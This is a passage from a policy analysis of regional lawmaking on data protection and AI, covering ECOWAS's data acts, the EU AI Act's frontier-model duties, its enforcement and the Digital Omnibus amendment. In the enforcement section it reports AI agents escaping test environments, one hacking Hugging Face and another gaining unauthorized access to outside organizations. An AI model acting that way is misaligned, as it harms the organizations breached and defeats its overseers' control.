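In return, national parliaments lost much of their freedom to write privacy law. They can no longer replace the GDPR's main duties with their own, even stricter ones, or correct a mistake in the law on their own. They kept some choices, such as setting the age at which children may consent to online services anywhere from 13 to 16, and adding conditions on the use of health and genetic data. Governments insisted on many of these exceptions during the negotiations, which lasted about four years.

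States lost less freedom than the change from directive to regulation suggests, because parts of the old directive already barred them from setting stricter rules. Spain had let companies use personal data without consent for their own legitimate interests only if, among other conditions, the data came from public sources. Although the directive left Spain to write its own law, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Spain could not add this restriction, because the directive's list of grounds for using data was complete. A directive on AI safety would need to say clearly that states may set stricter rules, or a court might later decide that they cannot.

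The Commission now issues fewer new directives and relies more on regulations, and the EU chose a regulation for the AI Act. But regulations can also depend on national laws. Slovenia's regulator could not impose GDPR fines until a supporting law took effect in January 2023, more than four years after companies had to start complying. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a regulation on cybersecurity in banks and other financial companies, required states to report their rules on penalties by January 2025. In July 2026 the Commission opened cases against Spain, France and Latvia because they had not reported all of them. OHADA's uniform acts have the same weakness because they also rely on national penalties.

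## ECOWAS: binding regional acts with weak enforcement

ECOWAS's supplementary acts bind its member states, but a government that ignores one does not face fines like the EU's. National parliaments usually have to pass a law before an act changes what companies must do, while OHADA's uniform acts don't need national laws to take effect. ECOWAS's record therefore helps show whether a common text achieves anything when the region cannot make states apply it. The clearest example is its 2010 act on personal data, which seems to have prompted some governments to draft laws. Several took many years to pass them, though, and other countries had passed theirs before the act existed.

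### A binding act with no deadline

The data act took about nine months to get through ECOWAS's institutions. The ECOWAS Parliament gave its opinion in May 2009, and the Council of Ministers recommended the text that November. The heads of state signed it in February 2010, and no national parliament had to ratify it.

National parliaments still had to pass their own laws, because the act consists mostly of instructions to governments. Under the text published by ECOWAS (2010), each member state "shall establish a legal framework" for the privacy of personal data. The act is part of the ECOWAS treaty, so a state that does nothing breaches the treaty. But the act sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to legislate. ECOWAS has had a general act on sanctions against member states since 2012, though its best-known sanctions have been for coups rather than for failing to pass required laws.

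Some of the drafting is also weak. One article requires each state to set up a data protection authority, then adds that any state without one "shall be encouraged" to do so. Under another, the act enters into force once ECOWAS and each member state have published it in their official gazettes. Read literally, this article would have let one government delay the act for all fifteen members by not publishing it. In practice, officials treated the act as binding from the start. The *Review of e-commerce legislation harmonization in ECOWAS* (2015), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, puts the deadline for states at February 2012, two years after adoption.

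### What the act asks for

According to *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework* (Lukanda, 2026), the 2010 act follows the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Companies and public bodies must normally tell the national authority before they process personal data, and they need its permission for riskier uses, such as processing genetic or biometric data. They usually need people's consent too. The authority's members take no instructions from anyone and may not be ministers or business executives. The authority can inspect companies, fine them and, in an emergency, stop them from processing data.

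One article bars decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated profiling of a person. This already restricts some uses of AI, such as software that assesses people without human review, but it does not address the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

The ECOWAS data protection act lets companies send personal data to non-member countries only if those countries protect it adequately. It sets no such condition for transfers between members, even if the receiving state has no data law. In 2015, a company in Senegal had to consider whether Canada protected data adequately before sending customer records there, but it did not have to consider this for Guinea, which had not begun to draft a data law.

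### Laws and drafts in March 2015

Three years after the deadline, six of the fifteen members had a data protection law. That figure alone is weak evidence of the act's effect, because states might have passed the same laws without it. UNCTAD's review also covers subjects on which ECOWAS had adopted no common text, which allows a rough comparison.

| Subject | ECOWAS text | States with a law | States with a draft |
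|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic transactions | Supplementary act, 2010 | 8 | 5 |
| Personal data | Supplementary act, 2010 | 6 | 4 |
| Cybercrime | Directive, 2011 | 4 | 6 |
| Online consumer protection | None | 6 | 3 |
| Domain names | None | 7 | 0 |
| Online content | None | 3 | 0 |

States had passed 18 laws on the three subjects with an ECOWAS text and 16 on the three without one. But they had 15 drafts under way on the subjects with a text and only three on the others. This fits the idea that a regional text gets officials to draft laws, even if it can't make parliaments vote on them. The comparison is crude, because rules on domain names are easier to write than rules on cybercrime, and ECOWAS may have chosen the subjects on which its members were furthest behind.

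The dates of the six data laws weaken the case that the act led countries to pass them. Cabo Verde legislated in 2001, Burkina Faso in 2004, Senegal in 2008 and Benin in 2009. Only Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire passed their first data laws after the heads of state signed the act. The act may partly have copied what ECOWAS's more advanced members were already doing.

Governments received help along with the text. In 2013 and 2014, UNCTAD and the ECOWAS Commission, the organization's executive, trained 315 officials and legislators online and brought 69 delegates to workshops on the new rules. A small state with no specialists in data law could use the act as a template and ask the trainers how to adapt it. This kind of help does not require enforcement powers. It did not reach everyone, though. Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, which had no data law to build on, still had no draft in 2015.

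### Nigeria's thirteen years

Nigeria has about half of the region's people, so the act could not protect most West Africans until Nigeria applied it. In 2015 Nigeria had only a draft law. Its information technology agency issued general data protection rules in 2019, and parliament passed a full statute in 2023, thirteen years after the ECOWAS act and eleven after the deadline.

Even then, the act may not have been the main reason. Nigeria's 2019 rules and its 2023 statute both borrow heavily from the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016. Nigerian companies that handled Europeans' data had commercial reasons to want similar rules at home. If Nigeria adopted its rules because of the GDPR, after a binding regional text had failed to prompt them, its case looks more like the Brussels effect than regional harmonization.

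Other members made progress too. In 2015, Niger had only a draft law and Mali had partial rules, but data protection authorities from both countries attended a January 2026 meeting described by CNDP (2026), Morocco's data regulator. With Nigeria, that brings the total to at least nine of the original fifteen members.

### The revised act of July 2026

ECOWAS adopted a new version of the act on 19 July 2026 at a summit in Lungi, Sierra Leone, as its *Final Communique* (2026) confirms. Experts from the member states had approved a draft in November 2024. The draft went to telecommunications ministers in March 2026, and allAfrica's *Ecowas Parliament Endorses Eliminating Roaming Charges* (2026) reports that the ECOWAS Parliament backed it in May.

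The communiqué does not describe the new act's contents. The fullest account comes from Lukanda, who works for a law firm that advises businesses in the region. He says the act makes national authorities more independent and gives people rights similar to the rights to erase their data or move it to another company. He expects businesses to have to keep records, report data breaches and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. He says standard contracts will make data transfers within ECOWAS easier, while transfers outside Africa will face stricter conditions. He expects national implementation to follow, so twelve governments now have to update their laws or write new ones.

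Nearly everything Lukanda lists is also in the GDPR, though he says ECOWAS did not simply copy foreign law. The EU and Germany supported the revision, according to ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024). At the experts' meeting, Patricia Adusei-Poku, head of Ghana's data protection commission, urged delegates to ensure the text reflected an authentic African perspective. Outside funding can give a region a law it might not have been able to draft alone, but it also gives the funders some influence over the model the law follows.

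Sixteen years is a long time between versions, though the EU took 21 years to replace its 1995 directive with the GDPR. The 2010 act's amendment procedure did not require such a long wait. The Commission had thirty days to send a proposed amendment to the member states, which then had three months to comment before the ministers considered it.

The delay did less damage than an outdated uniform act would have, because no state had to wait for the others. Nigeria could pass a modern statute in 2023 while the regional text was still based on a European law from 1995. The delay mainly hurt states that relied on the regional template. Governments with the fewest specialists stood to gain the most from a common model, but they had an outdated one to copy for the longest time.

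The act probably helped some states adopt rules they would not have written alone, or at least not as soon. This is plausible for Niger, which had a draft in 2015 and later set up an authority, but unlikely for Senegal, which had its own law two years before the act.

### Court judgments that governments don't carry out

People can bring human rights claims against states to the ECOWAS Court of Justice without first suing in national courts. The court can order a government to pay compensation or change its conduct. The court's president, Ricardo Gonçalves, argues in allAfrica's *Ecowas Court Pressures Civil Society to Close Enforcement Gap* (2026) that its judgments are binding and immediately enforceable, but that weak national structures and political hesitation limit their effect. The ECOWAS Commission's *Management Performance Compendium* (2026), a handover record for its new leaders,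 acknowledges that compliance depends on states' good faith.

In February 2026, Gonçalves reported that the court had received 128 cases against Nigeria since 2001. Of these, 66 were closed, Nigeria had carried out the judgments in 10, and it had yet to do so in 52. The three groups add up to 128, so the closed cases seem to be separate from the other two groups. If so, Nigeria has carried out 10 of 62 judgments, or about 16%. allAfrica's headline, *Nigeria Implemented Only 10 of 66 Cases Passed in 25 Years* (2026), instead compares the 10 with the 66 closed cases. These figures cover only one country, and they don't distinguish a small compensation payment from a change in the law.

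Each government is supposed to name an authority to enforce the ECOWAS court's judgments. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *ECOWAS summit charts path to compliance with court rulings*, these authorities were still discussing how to work together at their second meeting, in Cotonou, Benin.

A stronger court would only partly solve the problem for AI safety. Someone harmed by a foreign company's model could bring a human rights case arguing that a government had failed to protect them. The judgment would bind that government, which might then have to find a way to make the company change.

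### Trade rules on paper and at the border

ECOWAS has had similar trouble with trade, its oldest field of work. Its trade liberalisation scheme lets goods made in the region cross borders duty-free if the trader has a certificate of origin. The ECOWAS Commission counts about 15,000 certificates a year, while trade between members is worth an estimated $150 billion. If all of that trade used the scheme, each certificate would cover an average of $10 million in goods. Some goods, such as unprocessed farm produce, do not need a certificate, but the gap is far too large for this exemption to explain all of it.

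The Commission blames traders' unfamiliarity with the scheme, complicated procedures and border posts that do not consistently recognize the certificates. A trader with a right under regional law may therefore still pay at the border because an official rejects the certificate. Campaigns against unauthorized checkpoints cut their number from about 300 to 200, but officials typically set them up again within months.

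Members have also been slow to give up revenue. By July 2026, Côte d'Ivoire was the only one of the twelve to have removed the air travel taxes covered by a decision of the heads of state.

Rules on money laundering are a more hopeful case. The region's countries score about 55% for having the required laws and procedures, and significantly lower for how well these work. Yet Burkina Faso, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal all improved enough between 2022 and 2026 to leave the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, a global body that names countries with weak controls. Foreign banks may be more suspicious of listed countries, which gives governments a reason to reform that does not depend on ECOWAS. AI safety has no comparable list, and governments in a region that imports its AI models might care less about being on one.

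Weak finances would limit any attempt by ECOWAS to enforce AI rules itself. In June 2026 its members owed more than a fifth of all the levies it had charged them since 2003, and the Commission had 448 vacant posts. A regional laboratory for testing AI models would depend on the same governments for money and compete with those vacancies for staff.

### Three members leave

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in January 2024 that they would leave ECOWAS, and their withdrawal took effect a year later. All three had military governments that had taken power in coups. After Niger's coup in July 2023, ECOWAS gave the new rulers seven days to step down and authorized the use of force, but it did not intervene. *Réformer la CEDEAO pour une ère en mutation* (Sow and Li, 2025) describes a widespread perception that ECOWAS applied double standards to coups.

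ECOWAS pressed its members hardest over coups, and three of them left. None left because of data or trade law, but the dispute points to a limit on enforcement in any regional group, since a government under enough pressure can leave. A group that threatened a member with severe penalties over an AI law would have to consider whether that member valued the other benefits of membership enough to stay.

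When a state leaves ECOWAS, the common rule stops binding it, but the national law that implemented the rule remains. According to CNDP, a year after the withdrawal, the data authorities of all three countries met other regulators in Marrakech as members of a network that also includes Morocco and Chad. A directly applicable rule would be more fragile. If a state left OHADA, the uniform acts would lose their treaty basis there, and its parliament would have to replace them or decide to keep them. Requiring national laws slows harmonization in ECOWAS, but it also helps the results survive a political break.

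The three states that left ECOWAS have no duty to adopt the revised data act, so their laws could stay as they are while their neighbours' become stricter. Their exit also complicates data transfers. Under the 2010 act, a company in Benin that sends data to Niger should now check that Niger protects it adequately, because Niger is no longer a member. However, other parts of the act treat members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union like ECOWAS members, and the three states remain in that union.

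The three states that left ECOWAS still take part in some regional cooperation. ECOWAS's anti-money-laundering body admitted them as non-ECOWAS members, and they remain in OHADA, which was created by a separate treaty. ECOWAS is negotiating with the three as a bloc over trade and free movement, and has told its members not to make separate deals that threaten its cohesion. Like the anti-money-laundering body, a regional AI agreement could admit non-members to its incident reporting system.

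### Proposals for AI rules

The African Union, to which all these countries belong, has moved slowly on binding digital law. It adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in June 2014, but the convention needed fifteen ratifications and entered into force only in June 2023. After that, ECOWAS ministers were still recommending that member states ratify it. In 2024 the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy, which encourages governments to develop their own policies and laws but does not oblige them to.

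Supplementary acts avoid the wait for ratification, but Nigeria's experience with data protection suggests that much of the delay comes later. Members of the ECOWAS Parliament have proposed such an act for AI. At a committee meeting in Dakar, Senegal, around the start of July 2025, the Speaker's representative called for a legal framework (Pulse Nigeria's *ECOWAS Parliament pushes for legal framework on AI in education*, 2025). The committee wanted a "Community Act on AI", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *ECOWAS Parliament seeks regional AI framework, says edtech now a necessity*. That September, the Speaker said the parliament's work would lay the foundation for regulation, and mentioned the danger of disinformation (allAfrica's *Ecowas Parliament Adopts UA19,636,030 for 2026 Budget*).

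These proposals have little to do with frontier safety. The Dakar meeting was about technology in education, and speakers were most concerned with ethics, data protection and equal access. Senegal's education minister, Moustapha Guirassy, warned against merely consuming foreign AI. He suggested a West African pact with an ethical charter, teaching materials in African languages and a regional innovation fund. Countries that build no frontier models can reasonably worry more about depending on foreign companies than about how those companies test their next release. But under such a pact, the region would still rely on other governments to require the tests.

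The parliament can only recommend an AI act, and the heads of state had not adopted one by the July 2026 summit. In their communiqué, they welcomed new rules on open data, electronic communications, digital governance, roaming and cybersecurity, but did not mention an AI act. The nearest commitment is in a November 2025 declaration from Cotonou (World Bank, 2025) that sets a goal of three fully operational regional centres of excellence in AI and calls for harmonized data protection. The centres might eventually train people who could evaluate models, but the goal places no duty on developers.

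The ECOWAS data act requires a company based outside the region to name a representative when it asks a national authority for permission to process personal data. If ECOWAS writes an AI act, it could require the same of foreign developers, so that regulators have someone to contact after an incident. But in a state with no regulator, no authority could hold the representative to account.

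## The EU AI Act: how strict a common AI rule is and how fast it changes

OHADA, ECOWAS and the EU's directives can only suggest how a regional law on frontier AI might turn out. The EU AI Act is such a law and is already in force, so it is a direct test of two of the critics' predictions: that a group of states will settle on a weak rule, and that they will then be unable to change it in time.

The first prediction looks mostly wrong so far, because the act demands more of developers than three of the EU's largest governments wanted in 2023. The second is harder to judge. The EU amended the act only two years after publishing it, but mainly to postpone parts of it, and it didn't change the duties for frontier AI.

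### The duties on the most powerful models

The act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

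Article 55 gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and the computers that hold it adequately secure.

The word "adequately" is vague, so the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. A developer that signs must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and sends the AI Office a report around the time of release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one the developer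 has already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. New York's usual deadline of 72 hours is shorter than all of these except the one for critical infrastructure.

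The chapter sets demanding procedures but lets each company decide how much risk to accept, so two developers could both follow it even if one released a model that the other would have held back. The AI Office can challenge a company's choice, so the strictness of the rule depends a good deal on how confident its officials are. The duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

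### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests, with one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Unlike under NIS2, no national parliament had to pass a law first.

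Two incidents from the summer became the Act's first real cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews reported on 14 October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarized in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not name the companies.

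In September, a Commission spokesman threatened to go further, saying that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

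The act may not cover what happened, however, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption applies to the two companies' tests. The Commission could argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into a real company. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. But if the lawyers are right, the EU regulates models strictly once they are on the market and hardly at all while they are being tested a few weeks earlier.

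The same doubt applies to incident reporting. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Benifei helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the act. Either OpenAI did not think it had to report the attack to the AI Office, or the reporting duty worked too slowly to be useful.

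Four months is too short to show whether the AI Office will be strict. Its first requests came quickly, and it did not simply accept what the companies had volunteered. It has not yet shown that it will fine a large American developer or take a model off the market. Uuk notes that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests the groups were not sure it would happen.

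### What France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted one after ChatGPT appeared, and its June 2023 version would have required every developer of a large general-purpose model to identify and reduce risks with the help of independent experts. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They preferred codes of conduct that companies would write themselves, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules.

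If the act had needed unanimity, as an OHADA uniform act does, any one of France, Germany and Italy could have insisted on self-regulation. Under qualified-majority voting, a proposal fails if at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population refuse to support it. The three countries have about 47% of the population, so they needed one more state to block the act. They also faced a parliament that had its own veto and wanted stricter rules than they did.

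The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The duties became binding, with fines, but the strictest apply only to models above the 10²⁵ threshold, which very few had crossed at the time. The deal left the details to a code that companies could help shape, and the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

The EU AI Act's common rule on frontier models was much stricter than the least demanding government wanted, and it is the best evidence in this field against the claim that common rules sink to the lowest common denominator. But nobody knows what the 27 states would have done alone. None of them had a law on frontier models, and most would probably not have written one, though a few might have gone further than the act does. For France, Germany and Italy, at least, the common rule was almost certainly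 stricter than any they would have passed in 2023.

The act is also stricter than California's SB 53 because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as disclose them, and lets officials order changes.

### How the code changed between drafts

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, missed a deadline in May, and finished in July. Developers had many chances to ask for lighter duties, so the drafts give some idea of how much lobbying influenced the code.

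The clearest change was to the list of systemic risks. The first draft named six, but by the third draft only the four in the final code were compulsory. Large-scale discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers need only consider, and civil society groups objected. Automated AI research was also no longer listed as a separate risk, though the final code still mentions it as a capability that can create other risks. Removing it from the list looks like a poor choice in hindsight, because AI systems now do a growing share of the leading developers' research.

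The security rules became less specific. The third draft named a published security level that developers should reach, meant to stop criminal hacking groups and dishonest employees. Under the final code, each developer sets its own security goal, which must still cover non-government hackers and insiders. A developer that takes the rules seriously would do much the same under either version, but an official would have found the earlier wording easier to enforce.

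The drafters kept the main parts of the chapter, including risk assessment before release, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The result is vague in some places, particularly on acceptable risk, which fits Stephan's complaint about international texts, but it is still more precise than Article 55.

### What member states may still add

The act is maximum harmonization for most purposes. Its preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it. That statement does not mention general-purpose models, and no court has settled how much freedom states keep to regulate them. They probably have very little, because the act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on these models.

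If France required an outside laboratory to approve every frontier model before it could be sold there, a developer could argue that the rule blocks a product the act permits, and would probably win. Under Article 114 of the EU's main treaty, France could ask the Commission to approve a stricter national rule, but the rule would have to rest on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and address a problem specific to France. Concern about biological weapons would be unlikely to qualify.

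The act does leave states some freedom to regulate how people use AI. They may pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and may restrict police use of facial recognition more tightly than the act does. The act does not cover military or national security uses. States also keep most of their criminal law. Italy's AI law of 2025 made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, but the same law declares that it adds no duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the act.

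These exceptions barely help with frontier safety. In the five-state example, Z could protect its workers from being managed by AI but could not require a stricter test for dangerous capabilities. If Article 55 and the code do not cover a danger, the 27 national parliaments have to wait for the EU to act.

### Five speeds of amendment

Whether a rule takes too long to change depends on how fast AI changes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

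The EU can change its rules on frontier AI in five ways.

| What changes | Who decides | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act itself | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About 8 months for the 2026 amendment | 2.3 |
| The computing threshold, by delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts | 0.8 to 1.7 |
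| Guidelines | The Commission | No fixed period | – |
| The code of practice | Independent experts, with a Commission assessment | About 9 months for the first version | 2.6 |
| Harmonized standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | 41 months from the request to the first standard | 11.4 |

The last column is a rough guide to how much can change while officials work. It uses METR's recent pace throughout, so it overstates progress in the earlier years.

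A delegated act lets the Commission change specified details of a law without reopening all of it. For frontier AI, the most important of these details is the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Commission can raise or lower. It can also change the benchmarks it uses to identify powerful models. Under Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), either institution has three months to object to a change and can extend that period by three more. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

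A single government cannot stop a delegated act, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. OHADA lacks this kind of technical annex. But the Commission can also use delegated acts to loosen the rules. Raising the threshold to the American level in May 2026 would have exempted most of the models that Epoch AI counted, unless the Commission designated them individually. Nor can the Commission use delegated acts to create new duties, such as compulsory outside audits.

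Guidelines are quicker, since the Commission can publish them on its own authority. In July 2025 it used them to explain that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a developer's duties roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and a developer can challenge the Commission's reading.

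The experts could revise the code to cover a new danger without a vote by governments. But the companies would have to agree to the revision, and those that never signed the code could ignore it.

### A standard that took 41 months

A harmonized standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, and companies that meet one are presumed to comply with the law it supports. The AI Act relies heavily on such standards for high-risk systems. For example, the act requires these systems to be accurate and robust, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy and robustness.

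The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, describes delays in writing the standards for the act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

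The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It treats the code of practice as a comparable tool, but a company that follows the code is not presumed to comply with the Act, as it would be if it followed a harmonized standard.

The lack of a standard is partly an advantage for frontier safety. Romano criticized the Basel rules for giving every bank the same reason to make the same mistake. A standard on testing models, requested in 2023 and finished three years later, might have done little to address agents that break out of their test environments, but developers who met it could have presumed that they complied with the Act. The code is easier to replace than a standard, and the AI Office can still ask a signatory for more. However, developers and officials are less certain about what counts as enough.

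### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Slow progress on the standards led to the act's first amendment. The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but first had to settle how the act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the largest group of duties on high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

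Its main effect was to postpone those duties.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exam scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on the output of AI generators already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council say the high-risk rules were delayed because the standards were late and so were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. An EU regulation doesn't have to be written into national law, but this part of the act still depended on 27 governments to set up offices.

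The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

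Some duties became lighter. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" will keep some products out of the high-risk group. Machinery moved to its own safety law, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

Other changes made the act stricter. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider intends this or fails to take reasonable precautions against it. The Commission's original proposal did not contain this ban. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole charge of most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In those cases the office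 can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Large developers therefore have fewer chances to choose a lenient national regulator. The regulation also requires the office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10²⁵ threshold and the frontier developers' duties, or Article 101, which sets the fines. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on the original date. The one notable change in this area was that the Commission lost the power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, which might have extended it to companies that had refused to sign. It can now only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

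### Two years against a 3.6-month doubling

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024 and this amendment on 24 July 2026, just over 24 months later. At METR's recent pace, time horizons would have doubled almost seven times in that period, growing about 110-fold. The true figure is probably lower, because METR's estimates rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, or one doubling about every four months. METR used harder tasks for the later measurement.

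Even at the lower rate, the models Europeans used in July 2026 could do far longer tasks than the models legislators had in mind. But a general duty to evaluate models and reduce serious risks still applies as models improve. Article 55 applied to autonomous agents in 2026, although few people were using any when the EU wrote it. The specific parts, such as the threshold and the list of dangers in the code, go out of date fastest, but the EU can update both without amending the act. The EU had good reason to draft the law this way, though the Commission may not use these faster routes.

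The comparison with METR's figures also does little to explain why the EU acted when it did. Legislators were trying to beat a deadline that their own institutions had made hard to meet, not responding to more capable models.

### Flexibility or easy weakening

The Omnibus shows that Scharpf's trap does not constrain the EU much in this field. The EU took it from proposal to law in about eight months, without needing the consent of the most reluctant government. OHADA has always taken at least thirteen years between versions of its early acts.

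That speed came mostly from the August deadline. Without an agreement, companies would have had to follow rules that lacked technical standards, in countries that often had no working regulator. This put pressure on everyone to postpone the rules. Legislators face no similar pressure when a rule is too weak, because it just stays in place. A group that can amend its law by majority vote may still find it easier to loosen the law than to tighten it.

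The delay could also reward slow work on the standards. Companies help write them, and those that dislike the high-risk rules have now seen that late standards can postpone the rules. There is no proof that anyone delayed on purpose, and technical disagreement is enough to explain the missed deadlines. But these companies still have an incentive to delay, which the EU could have reduced by applying the duties on a fixed date, with temporary guidance from the Commission.

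Some critics think the EU changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time. If she is right about the content, the Omnibus weakened the act only slightly, since most of the high-risk duties will apply in full in 2027 and 2028 unless the EU postpones them again.

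The new ban on sexual deepfakes is the best evidence that the EU can also tighten its rules quickly. Legislators added it during the negotiations, and it began to apply about a year after the Commission's first proposal. But the victims were easy to identify, and few companies wanted to defend the practice in public. Stricter duties on frontier developers would have powerful opponents, and the people those duties protect might never know they had been protected.

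The frontier duties were not delayed, partly because they did not depend on standards or on 27 national offices, both of which were late. They relied on a code and a central office instead. OHADA or ECOWAS could copy that arrangement, though either would have to find the money and staff for a central office.

The research exemption would be a harder test of whether the EU can tighten its rules. If a court agrees that the act does not cover models escaping during tests, the Commission could not fix this with a delegated act, and a new code would bind only the companies that accepted it. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the act. They would have no deadline, and developers would probably oppose the change. At the speed of the Omnibus, the amendment would take about eight months, long enough for time horizons to double twice.
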